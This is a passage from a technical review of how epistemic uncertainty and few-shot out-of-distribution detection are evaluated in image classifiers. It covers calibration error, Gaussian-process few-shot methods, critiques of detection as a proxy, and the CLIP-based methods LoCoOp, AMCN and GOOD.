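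Researchers use the test anyway because they have few alternatives. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual reason: nobody knows an input's true epistemic uncertainty, so researchers have to evaluate estimates of it on practical tasks instead.

### Calibration error

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence score leaves it unchanged. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, does change. The usual way to measure it is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions:

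$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions are in bin $b$. Here is an example with 20 known queries in a 5-way episode:

| Queries | Confidence | Share labelled correctly | Gap | Gap after halving the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Halving raises the ECE from 0.1 to 0.35. Comparing average confidence with overall accuracy would not have revealed the original error, because both are 0.7.

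A model can also have a perfect ECE and be useless. In a balanced 5-way episode, a classifier that always gives every class a probability of 20% is right 20% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But its confidence is the same for every input, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

ECE is very noisy in a single episode. If 75 queries fall into ten bins, each bin has about eight. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a true accuracy of 80% in one of these bins. With eight queries, the measured accuracy will be off by about 12 percentage points on average. With 800, it will be off by about one point. Because ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, these errors don't cancel out, and averaging ECE over many small episodes gives a number that is stable but too high.

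Pooling the queries from all episodes before binning avoids this, but it can hide miscalibration within individual episodes. Suppose a model always has a confidence of 0.7, and 90% of its labels are right in easy episodes but only 50% in hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the pooled accuracy is 70% and the pooled ECE is zero, although the confidence is off by 20 points in every episode. Someone with a single support set has only one of those episodes and can't tell from the pooled ECE which kind it is.

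### A Gaussian process for each episode

Snell and Zemel built a classifier meant to represent epistemic uncertainty, and tested its accuracy, calibration and detection of out-of-episode queries. The classifier uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before the model has any labels, many different functions could score images for "Newfoundland". The support labels make most of these functions improbable, and the model's uncertainty about a query is how much the remaining functions' scores for it vary.

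How far a support photograph affects a query depends on the covariance between their scores. The covariance function they mainly use is

$$k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}') = e^{\alpha}\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the embeddings of the two images and $\alpha$ is a learned number. If a query's embedding is at right angles to every support embedding, the covariance is zero and the support labels have no effect. All its class scores then keep their starting mean of zero and their full starting spread. This is how epistemic uncertainty should behave on a truly unfamiliar input, provided the encoder puts such inputs at right angles to the known ones.

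The difficult part is updating the distribution on the support labels, because the softmax gives no exact formula for the result. Snell and Zemel replace it with a product of comparisons between the labelled class and each other class. If $f_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$,

$$p(y=i \mid \mathbf{f}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-(f_i-f_j)}} \;\geq\; \prod_{j\neq i}\sigma(f_i-f_j).$$

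The softmax and the product often give similar values. With scores of 2, 0 and 0, the softmax gives the first class 0.79 and the product gives 0.78. The advantage of the product is that each factor is a yes-or-no comparison. The method draws an extra random number from the Pólya-Gamma distribution for each comparison, and once those numbers are fixed, the class scores follow a normal distribution. It then alternates between drawing the extra numbers and drawing the scores, for 50 rounds at test time. The computation grows with the cube of the number of support images, which is manageable with 25 of them.

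Snell and Zemel trained two versions of their model. One maximises the probability of all the labels in an episode, and the other maximises the probability of the query labels given the support labels. They tested both on eight combinations of datasets and shots. The query-label version was more accurate than every rival in three of them, and the all-labels version was in two others.

They compared the calibration of representative methods over 3,000 5-way 5-shot episodes of CUB birds. Besides ECE, they used the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, summed over classes. The two versions of their method were the best calibrated overall. Their method was also generally the best at detecting out-of-episode queries.

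These results give less support than they appear to for the idea that good uncertainty and good detection go together, because the two tests used different quantities. The detection test used the largest class score before the softmax, while the calibration test used the final probabilities. Neither test separately measured the spread of the class scores, which is how a Gaussian process represents uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

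### Accurate but unreliable baselines

Two of the rival methods use fine-tuning. Feature Transfer trains an ordinary classifier on the base classes, then trains a new final layer on each support set. Baseline++ does the same with a cosine distance. Snell and Zemel found that these methods, particularly Baseline++, can be very accurate but give unreliable uncertainty estimates.

They also added severe noise to both the support images and the queries. The table gives 5-way 5-shot results on miniImageNet. A lower Brier score is better, and a classifier that always assigns 20% to each of the five classes scores $0.8^2 + 4 \times 0.2^2 = 0.80$.

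| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images | Brier score, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Transfer | 60.5% | 22.6% | 0.799 |
| Baseline++ | 66.2% | 23.8% | 0.797 |
| Prototypical network | 64.1% | 30.0% | 0.781 |
| Deep Kernel Transfer | 62.9% | 27.8% | 0.792 |
| Bayesian MAML | 62.6% | 20.5% | 0.963 |
| Gaussian process, all labels | 64.6% | 30.0% | 0.776 |
| Gaussian process, query labels | 67.1% | 33.3% | 0.760 |

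On clean images, the accuracy of Baseline++ was within a point of the best Gaussian process. On noisy images, it was barely better than chance, but its Brier score was almost exactly the 0.80 that comes from giving every class equal probability, so it wasn't confident in its wrong labels. Snell and Zemel conclude that Bayesian approaches tend to be robust to noise, but the results in the table don't support this for Bayesian MAML. Its accuracy was also near chance, and its Brier score was much worse than 0.80, so it must have been confident in many wrong labels.

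The comparison may be unfair to the older Bayesian methods. Snell and Zemel had to write their own classification code for Bayesian MAML, and they adapted only its final layer because the full method was slow. They also had to reimplement Ravi and Beatson's method, and their version reached 37.7% accuracy in 1-shot episodes on miniImageNet, compared with the 45.0% Ravi and Beatson reported.

Deep Kernel Transfer is also a Gaussian process method, but it treats class labels as the numbers −1 and 1 and fits them with normally distributed errors. Snell and Zemel suspect this is why its uncertainty estimates were poor. Their small experiment on iris flowers is some evidence against this explanation, because the normal-error approach had the lowest ECE with up to 15 examples per class.

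The method also has a theoretical weakness. With five classes, the product turns one support label into four comparisons and treats them as independent evidence, which can make the model overconfident. So the good calibration on birds, where the trained system's probabilities roughly matched its accuracy, doesn't show that the underlying distribution over functions was right.

### Detection as a proxy in 2026

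Using OOD detection as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty is still standard practice. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, present a software package for uncertainty methods and use it to compare 23 of them. They write that this is the most common way to use OOD detection when evaluating uncertainty. Their second test is selective prediction, in which a model declines to label the images it is least sure of. They measure the average accuracy on the remaining images as the share of declined images grows.

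| Method | ImageNet, selective prediction | ImageNet, AUROC | CIFAR-10, selective prediction | CIFAR-10, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.7% | 77.9% | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 91.4% | 80.3% | 99.4% | 91.9% |
| Bayesian neural network | 93.0% | 77.8% | 98.2% | 83.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 93.5% | 82.0% | 99.7% | 92.8% |
| Sub-ensemble | 90.2% | 73.3% | 99.4% | 49.8% |
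| Credal relative likelihood | 92.7% | 82.7% | 99.6% | 95.1% |

The AUROCs are for "far" OOD images, which come from clearly different datasets. None of these results are few-shot. The networks trained on tens of thousands of CIFAR-10 images or more than a million ImageNet images, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to support sets of five images. But the table still shows how OOD detection can be an incomplete proxy for sound uncertainty.

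The results for temperature scaling are the hardest to reconcile with the proxy. The method divides all class scores by one number, fitted on held-out images from the known classes. Hofman and colleagues say such calibration methods can capture only aleatoric uncertainty. Yet temperature scaling raised the AUROC on ImageNet by more than two points and beat the Bayesian neural network, which is supposed to represent epistemic uncertainty.

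Dividing the class scores can change how images rank by top probability, unlike halving the final probabilities. Suppose one image's top class leads a single rival by 2 and three other classes by 20, while another image's top class leads all four rivals by 3.5. Their top probabilities are 0.88 and 0.89. Dividing the scores by two changes these to 0.73 and 0.59, so the first image now ranks higher. Such changes in ranking can raise or lower the model's AUROC even though it has learned nothing new about unfamiliar images.

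The sub-ensemble, which has ten final layers on top of one shared network, shows the opposite problem. On CIFAR-10 it was among the better methods for selective prediction, but it detected unknown inputs no better than chance. Selective prediction used its total uncertainty, while detection used only the disagreement between the final layers. These layers all receive the same features, so they probably learned nearly the same thing and hardly disagreed.

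An AUROC also depends on the formula used for epistemic uncertainty, not only on the quality of the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares three formulas and finds that the entropy-based one usually detects OOD images best, though this can depend on the kind of shift. Another formula gives zero whenever the classifiers agree on the top class, even if one is 99% sure of "Newfoundland" and another is only 51% sure.

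### Uncertainty about the label

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an image, while OOD detection is meant to determine whether the image comes from a different distribution. These two questions can have different answers.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and classifiers are understandably less certain about these known images. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with OOD images, the AUROC was around 0.6. Classifiers can also label unknown images confidently. On pictures of striped textures, the models' uncertainty looked just like their uncertainty on ImageNet photographs, and every method did about as well as chance.

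They argue that separating the epistemic part doesn't solve this. With unlimited data from the known classes, a model would become certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but unknown images would still exist. They tested this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that kept a distribution over the weights of its final layer. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a classifier without one.

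This last argument concerns the limit of unlimited data, so it has less force in few-shot learning, where the support set is tiny. In the tests by Mehta and colleagues, MSP was better at detection with ten examples per class than with five.

Another argument from Li and colleagues applies fully to few-shot learning. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether it could detect dogs as unknown inputs. Its training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, so their embeddings overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of only 0.537. A few-shot encoder has the same problem if its base classes never required it to tell Labradors from Newfoundlands, because no confidence score can recover a difference that is missing from the embeddings.

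### Density, likelihood ratios and regret

Paplhám and colleagues make the objection mathematical. The best possible score for OOD detection is the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(\mathbf{x})}{p_{\text{id}}(\mathbf{x})},$$

which compares how probable an input is among the OOD data and among the known data. This ratio doesn't involve the labels or the classifier's mistakes. It also changes whenever a researcher picks a different OOD dataset, although the model's knowledge stays the same.

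The proxy works perfectly in one special case, when OOD inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* cites results that epistemic uncertainty is roughly proportional to $1/p_{\text{id}}(\mathbf{x})$. An uncertainty with this proportionality ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood ratio does if $p_{\text{ood}}$ is constant. Photographs of Labradors and Tibetan terriers don't meet this condition, because they are not spread evenly over all possible photographs.

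A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows the difference. Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown inputs one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best score is $x$ itself, with an AUROC of 92.1%. A score of $1/p_{\text{id}}$ reaches only 85.5% because it gives −2 and 2 the same value, although an input at −2 is about 400 times as probable among the known data as among the unknown. So a perfect estimate of this kind of uncertainty would detect unknown inputs less well than $x$, which doesn't estimate uncertainty.

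Paplhám and colleagues propose measuring regret instead, the part of a model's expected error that the best possible predictor would avoid. They use datasets such as CIFAR-10H, where about 50 people labelled each image, and treat the shares of votes as the true label probabilities. Suppose 60% of people call a blurry image a cat and 40% call it a dog. A model that answers "cat" is wrong 40% of the time, but so is the best possible predictor, so the model's regret is zero. A model that answers "dog" is wrong 60% of the time, so its regret is 0.2. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be high where regret is high.

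They compared fourteen methods this way, and the ranking was mostly different from the rankings for OOD detection and active learning. Some methods near the top on one criterion were at the bottom on another. Chance probably doesn't explain these differences, because each ranking was stable when they repeated training with different random seeds.

But regret can't replace the out-of-episode test. It compares a prediction with the true label probabilities, and a Labrador has none when the only labels are "Newfoundland" and "pug". Regret measures whether a model's uncertainty is sound on known classes, so someone who needs the model to reject Labradors still has to test that separately.

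### How supporters of the test have answered

The replies so far are mostly practical. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) acknowledges Li and colleagues' argument that OOD detection with supervised models is misspecified, but still uses OOD detection as a test and adds others. Its model predicts a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. For one photograph, the set might contain every distribution that gives "Newfoundland" a probability between 60% and 90%. The added tests measure how often the set contains the true distribution (coverage) and how small the set is (efficiency). Both are necessary because a set containing every possible distribution would have perfect coverage but give the user no information.

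This only partly answers the objection. Good coverage is evidence about a model's uncertainty on known classes that AUROC can't provide, but it doesn't make the AUROC easier to interpret. Paplhám and colleagues conclude, more strictly, that researchers should state which decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support and test it on that decision.

The newer tests would be harder to run in few-shot learning because they need each image's true label probabilities. CIFAR-10H has only ten classes, so an episode with five known and five unknown classes would use all of them, and the encoder would have to train on another dataset.

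## How do the tests change when the model starts from large-scale pre-training?

Since about 2023, "few-shot OOD detection" has often meant a test that uses the classes of one fixed dataset instead of episodes. Researchers take a model pre-trained on millions of images and give it up to 16 labelled images of each class. They then test whether it can distinguish new images of those classes from images in other datasets.

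| | Test with episodes | Test with fixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes | Usually five, redrawn for every episode | All classes of one dataset, often 1,000 |
| Labelled images | 5 to 25 | 1,000 to 16,000, for 1,000 classes |
| Unknown images | Other classes of the same dataset | Usually other datasets |
| Earlier training | Base classes, kept apart from the test classes | Millions of images, which may include the test classes |
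| Repetition | Hundreds of episodes | A few training runs |

With fixed labels, unlike in episodes, the same image is always known or always unknown, so a score that ignores the labelled images can do very well. For example, one common set of unknown images shows only plants, so a score that only detected plants could separate most of these images from a known dataset with few plant classes.

In a third meaning of the phrase, the scarce examples are the unknown ones. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes "few-shot outlier exposure", in which the model trains on a few labelled images from the unknown dataset.

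### Was the 2023 benchmark the first?

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say they are the "first to establish a comprehensive benchmark" for few-shot OOD detection and that their paper pioneers the task. The second claim is wrong, because Wang, Vicol and colleagues proposed few-shot OOD detection tasks on four datasets in 2019, and Jeong and Kim published OOD-MAML in 2020. *LoCoOp* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which Dong and colleagues cite, credits Jeong and Kim with addressing few-shot OOD detection, although only on small datasets.

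Even the fixed-label design had a precedent in text, the 2022 chatbot study by Zhan and colleagues.

A narrower version of the first claim is reasonable, since Dong and colleagues systematically compared ways of fine-tuning a pre-trained image model with few labels, which the episodic tests had not done. But their benchmark can't replace those tests, because the known classes stay fixed after training.

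### Fine-tuning on two images per class

Dong and colleagues took the known classes from four datasets: ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes), Food-101 (101 dishes), Oxford Pets (37 breeds) and CIFAR-100. For the first three, the unknown images came from iNaturalist (plants), SUN and Places (mostly scenes), and Texture. For CIFAR-100, they came from Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The model received 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class, or the full training set.

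They started from a vision transformer, a type of image network, pre-trained on about 14 million images from ImageNet-21k. They adapted it in four ways:

- Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the network.
- A linear probe trains only a new final layer.
- Adapter tuning adds small trainable modules to each layer and leaves the original weights alone.
- Visual prompt tuning also leaves the original weights alone, but adds ten trainable vectors to the input of each layer.

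They then compared six confidence scores: MSP, entropy, the variance of the class probabilities, the largest class score before the softmax, energy and nearest neighbour. If $z_n$ is the score of class $n$ before the softmax, the energy score, with its sign chosen so that higher means known, is

$$s_{\text{energy}}(\mathbf{x}) = \log \sum_n e^{z_n}.$$

Unlike MSP, the energy score depends on how large the class scores are. With two classes, scores of 10 and 5 give the same MSP as scores of 3 and −2, about 0.993, but the energy scores are about 10 and 3. Dong and colleagues print the energy formula without the exponential. This is probably a misprint, because the sum of the raw scores can be negative and then has no logarithm.

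The nearest-neighbour score compares the query with every labelled image $\mathbf{x}_i$ and keeps the highest cosine similarity between embeddings:

$$s_{\text{NN}}(\mathbf{x}) = \max_i \cos\bigl(f(\mathbf{x}), f(\mathbf{x}_i)\bigr).$$

The paper calls this k-NN, but it uses only one neighbour.

The table gives the AUROC of the energy score on ImageNet-1k, averaged over the four unknown datasets.

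| Labelled images per class | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Adapters | Visual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.1% | 87.6% | 85.4% | 87.1% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 89.9% | 89.5% | 87.4% |
| 8 | 86.2% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 87.8% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 91.2% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| All | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.0% | 90.2% |

With two images per class, full fine-tuning was 18.5 points worse than a linear probe, but the gap was only 0.6 points with the full training set. Dong and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning on very few images destroys general knowledge from pre-training that helps with detection. To test this, they used the nearest-neighbour score on the pre-trained network without fine-tuning and got an AUROC of about 86%. After full fine-tuning on two images per class, the AUROC was only 76.0%.

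As a remedy, they also proposed joining the embeddings from the original and fine-tuned networks and training a new final layer on both. With full fine-tuning on two images per class, this raised the average AUROC of the six scores from 73.6% to 81.1%. But a plain linear probe averaged 87.1%, so someone with two images per class would do better not to fine-tune the whole network.

Adding labelled images did little to improve the nearest-neighbour score when the network stayed fixed. With a linear probe, its AUROC on ImageNet-1k was 85.9% with two images per class and 85.4% with all the labelled images. A larger collection makes a close match more likely for both known and unknown queries.

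No score was best in every setting. On CIFAR-100 with two images per class, nearest neighbour beat energy by 71.3% to 64.6% with a linear probe, but energy beat nearest neighbour by 77.5% to 70.5% with visual prompts. MSP, however, never had the highest AUROC in any of the 60 combinations of dataset, number of images and fine-tuning method in the main results, which cover every dataset except Oxford Pets. Small differences between the other scores should be treated with caution, because the printed AUROCs for entropy and variance are identical in five ImageNet-1k rows, and at least some of these are probably copying errors.

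The choice of unknown images mattered more than the choice of score. On Food-101, a linear probe with two images per class reached an energy AUROC of 99.6% but labelled only 47.9% of the dishes correctly. Distinguishing food from plants, scenes and textures is evidently easy. On CIFAR-100, where Dong and colleagues shrank the Tiny-ImageNet images to the same size as the known ones, no combination with two images per class exceeded 77.5%. They acknowledge that the first three tests mostly involve an obvious change in the kind of image, while the CIFAR-100 test involves a change of class.

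### Class names as prototypes

CLIP lets users define the known classes without any labelled images. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on about 400 million image-caption pairs so that matching images and captions have similar embeddings. To recognise pugs, a user can embed the text "a photo of a pug" and use the result much like a prototype.

The usual confidence score for CLIP is maximum concept matching (MCM). If $\mathbf{z}$ is the embedding of the image and $\mathbf{t}_n$ the embedding of the text for class $n$,

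$$s_{\text{MCM}}(\mathbf{x}) = \max_n \frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{t}_n)}}{\sum_m e^{\cos(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{t}_m)}}.$$

This is MSP with text embeddings as prototypes. Its value is not a meaningful probability, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. With 1,000 classes, even a perfect match with one class and the worst possible match with all the others would give

$$\frac{e}{e + 999\,e^{-1}} \approx 0.007.$$

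A user who rejected every image with a score below 0.5 would reject everything. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem.

Few-shot methods for CLIP often use prompt learning. CoOp, an earlier method for classification, replaces the words "a photo of a" with 16 vectors learned from the labelled images, while both encoders stay fixed. Miyai and colleagues found that CoOp's text embeddings can also pick up the background. If the few photographs of Newfoundlands show them on lawns, the embedding for "Newfoundland" may move towards lawns, giving a Labrador on a lawn too high a score.

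Their method, LoCoOp, changes the training to prevent this:

1. Divide each labelled photograph into 14 × 14 = 196 regions.
2. Compare each region with the text for all 1,000 classes.
3. If the photograph's own class is not among the region's 200 best matches, treat the region as background.
4. Penalise the learned vectors when a background region matches some classes much better than others.

LoCoOp's penalty is the same negative entropy that PEELER applies to unknown queries. Song and colleagues had also used backgrounds as unknown examples. LoCoOp works best with GL-MCM, which adds the best match between any single region and any class to the MCM score. The added term helps when the known object fills only a small part of the photograph.

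Miyai and colleagues tested it with ImageNet-1k as the known dataset and the same four unknown datasets. The table gives averages over the unknown datasets, from up to three training runs. FPR95 is the share of unknown images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of known ones.

| Method | Labelled images per class | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | 90.8% | 42.8% | 67.0% |
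| GL-MCM | 0 | 90.8% | 35.5% | 67.0% |
| CoOp with MCM | 1 | 90.0% | 44.8% | 66.2% |
| LoCoOp with GL-MCM | 1 | 92.1% | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| CoOp with MCM | 16 | 91.9% | 36.8% | 72.1% |
| LoCoOp with GL-MCM | 16 | 93.5% | 28.7% | 71.7% |

The pre-trained models had most of their detection ability before they used any labelled images. Sixteen thousand labelled images raised the AUROC of GL-MCM by 2.7 points, and with CoOp, one image per class made detection slightly worse than none. In an ordinary episode, a model couldn't do the task without a support set. A fixed-label result therefore needs a zero-shot comparison, which uses only the class names, to show what the labelled images contributed.

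### AMCN and the missing comparison

*Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) introduces AMCN, which uses prompts for unknown classes as well as known ones. For the unknown classes, it uses 50 prompts with class names taken from other datasets and 50 with learned names. Training pulls images of known classes towards the prompts for their own classes and away from the prompts for unknown classes. AMCN also gives each known class its own threshold, because some classes vary more than others.

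*Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* reports better results for AMCN than for any other few-shot method with the same number of labelled images. However, its figures for LoCoOp mostly match those of the weaker version, which uses MCM. Even GL-MCM with no labelled images had a lower FPR95 on iNaturalist than AMCN with eight per class (15.2% against 18.2%). The table compares AMCN's results with eight images per class to those that Miyai and colleagues published for LoCoOp with GL-MCM.

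| Unknown dataset | AMCN, AUROC | LoCoOp, AUROC | AMCN, FPR95 | LoCoOp, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 96.9% | 96.5% | 18.2% | 16.3% |
| SUN | 95.9% | 95.0% | 23.2% | 22.4% |
| Places | 94.0% | 91.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| Texture | 93.4% | 89.8% | 38.3% | 42.2% |

AMCN had a higher AUROC than LoCoOp on all four datasets, but LoCoOp had a lower FPR95 on three. A user who needs to keep 95% of the known images would therefore benefit from AMCN only on Texture.

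The averages in the AMCN paper are also wrong, and they understate the method's performance. With one image per class, the four FPR95 values average 28.5%, but the paper reports 30.9%. The AUROCs average 93.4%, but the paper reports 92.5%.

The threshold formula uses the standard deviation of the scores within a class, computed with the number of images minus one in the denominator. With one image per class, this means dividing zero by zero, so the one-shot results must come from some other rule.

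The borrowed class names could matter more if they include some of the test's unknown classes, because the model would then have information about what to reject. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) lists the use of such information as a common pitfall in OOD research. The AMCN paper states that the unknown data is unavailable during training, but it uses the same symbol for that data and for the datasets that supply the names. The paper should list the names, since removing AMCN's fixed-name prompts lowered its one-shot AUROC on Texture from 89.9% to 85.7%.

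### Harder unknown classes

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* that few-shot prompt learning overfits and does worse on other kinds of unknown image. They tested LoCoOp on two groups of harder sets. In the first, ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, two small sets of ImageNet classes that resemble each other, each serve in turn as the known set. The second keeps ImageNet-1k as the known set and takes unknown images from SSB-hard, NINCO and OpenImage-O.

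Their own method, GOOD, adds a penalty to LoCoOp for moving away from the original CLIP. If $u$ is the original model's highest class output for an image, training minimises

$$(1-u)\,L_{\text{train}} + 0.3\,u\,L_{\text{reg}},$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is LoCoOp's loss and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is the average absolute difference between the outputs of the new and the original model. The penalty therefore counts for more when the original model was confident. The table gives AUROCs.

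| Known classes | Unknown classes | MCM, no labelled images | LoCoOp | GOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 98.9% | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 97.7% | 92.3% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet-1k | SSB-hard | 64.4% | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet-1k | NINCO | 74.1% | 69.2% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet-1k | OpenImage-O | 91.8% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Average | | 85.4% | 81.6% | 85.3% |

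LoCoOp did worse than MCM on all five tests, so the labelled images hurt detection. GOOD recovered the loss but did no better than MCM, which needs no labelled images. On SSB-hard, all three had an FPR95 of about 90%, so a high average on the usual four datasets is weak evidence that a method can detect unknown classes that resemble the known ones.

With ImageNet-1k, all three of GOOD's AUROCs are identical to MCM's to two decimal places. On the usual four datasets, with the same 1,000 known classes, the one-shot version of GOOD differs from MCM by 0.5 to 2.7 points. A single trained model could produce both patterns, but that would be a surprising coincidence, and the paper doesn't explain it.

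On the usual datasets, GOOD's advantage over LoCoOp is also smaller than the paper's averages suggest. With one image per class and GL-MCM, GOOD's average AUROC is 92.0%. The paper gives LoCoOp's average as 91.1%, but LoCoOp's four values average 92.1%, so the two methods are level. GOOD had a lower FPR95 (31.2% against about 34.5%), but its accuracy on the known classes was about one point below LoCoOp's, with one or 16 images per class.

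Some work from 2026 uses no labelled images. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses the zero-shot setting, in which the model has no training images or labels from the user's task and can adapt only during the test. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts from fixed prompts and reports that learned prompts improve its results. It also tests known classes in altered versions of ImageNet to check whether a detector wrongly rejects them when their appearance changes.

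### Can a class from pre-training count as unknown?

CLIP has almost certainly trained on photographs of Labradors. If a user's known classes are Newfoundlands and pugs, should a Labrador still count as unknown?

Miyai and colleagues define the known classes by the user's task, as this literature does, so the model should reject every other class, even one it saw in pre-training. This suits someone sorting photographs of other dog breeds, who wants a Labrador rejected whether or not the model has seen one before. But the test can't show how the model would handle something new to it, such as a species that nobody had photographed before the model was trained.

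Episodic tests avoid this overlap by keeping the test classes out of training, which is hard to do with 400 million images from the web. With Dong and colleagues' model, the overlap affects the known classes too, because ImageNet-21k includes the classes of ImageNet-1k. Their "2-shot" model received two labelled images per class from the benchmark, but its encoder had already trained on many more images of the same classes. The results therefore show how well such an encoder adapts, but provide little evidence of how well a model learns a new class from two images.

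Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence on overlap between the pre-training data and the unknown classes. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, they compared encoders pre-trained on ImageNet-1k with and without its labels. They trained a linear probe on each encoder to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100, then measured how well MSP detected two kinds of unknown image: new photographs of 30 classes from the pre-training data (ImageNet-30) and small scene images unlike that data (LSUN-R).

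| Encoder and pre-training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, unfamiliar images (LSUN-R) | AUROC, familiar classes (ImageNet-30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 73.8% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50, without labels (MoCo v2) | 71.9% | 68.9% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S, with labels | 75.7% | 73.9% | 89.5% |
| ViT-S, without labels (iBOT) | 78.5% | 79.7% | 55.5% |
| ViT-S, without labels (DINO) | 76.5% | 78.2% | 56.6% |

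Each encoder pre-trained without labels was within three points of the labelled encoder of the same design in accuracy, and within six points in detecting unfamiliar images. In detecting images from the familiar classes, it was 31 to 34 points worse, and close to chance. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the embeddings are arranged. Training with labels packs each ImageNet class into its own cluster, usually away from the CIFAR classes. Without labels, the images of a class stay scattered, so some fall in regions that the linear probe assigns to a CIFAR class.

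CLIP had the same weakness. With a larger vision transformer, MSP detected ImageNet-30 with an AUROC of 93.4% after pre-training with ImageNet labels but 68.0% after CLIP pre-training, although CLIP was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100. This doesn't directly undermine LoCoOp or AMCN, which compare images with text instead of using a linear probe. The probes were also trained on all 50,000 CIFAR images, so these are not few-shot results.

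Overlap can therefore make a detector look better or worse. Dong and colleagues' encoder was trained with labels, which should help with familiar classes. This training may be one reason why their method, with 16 images per class, had an AUROC of 99.2% on the plants of iNaturalist, against 96.9% for LoCoOp, but only 89.8% on SUN, where LoCoOp had 95.1%. ImageNet-21k has many plant classes, and some may match those in the test. Nobody has checked this by retraining the encoder without them.

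Miyai and colleagues recommend using nearest neighbours on the original embeddings to detect familiar unknown classes. With MoCo v2, this raised the AUROC for ImageNet-30 from 49.2% to 100.0%. The perfect score is suspect because a detector could achieve it just by separating blurry images from sharp ones. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide and become blurry when enlarged for these encoders, while the ImageNet photographs are sharp.

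Two other results suggest that the blur contributed. Dong and colleagues shrank their Tiny-ImageNet images to 32 pixels to rule out this shortcut. With a linear probe and all the CIFAR-100 training images, their nearest-neighbour score reached only 83.7%, although they also used a different encoder and different unknown classes. When Miyai and colleagues used Caltech-101, a set of ordinary photographs, as the known dataset, the nearest-neighbour score with MoCo v2 was no longer perfect, but at 96.4% it was still well above the 85.4% for MSP.

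Another kind of overlap is a mistake in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces poor results on one benchmark to a class that the benchmark counted as unknown, even though the detector had been fitted to examples of it as known data. The benchmark therefore scored the detector as wrong whenever it recognised that class. Pre-training overlap is less clear-cut, because the encoder has seen the class but the detector has not been fitted to accept it as known.

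The direct way to measure the effect of pre-training overlap is to remove the overlapping classes and train again. *OpenPatch* (2023) did this for 3D objects, removing every class that matched or resembled one in the support set or the test. Performance fell slightly, and the paper attributes most of the drop to having less pre-training data. But the experiment removed the known and unknown classes together, so their effects could have partly cancelled out. A cleaner test would remove only the unknown classes and replace their images with the same number from unrelated classes.
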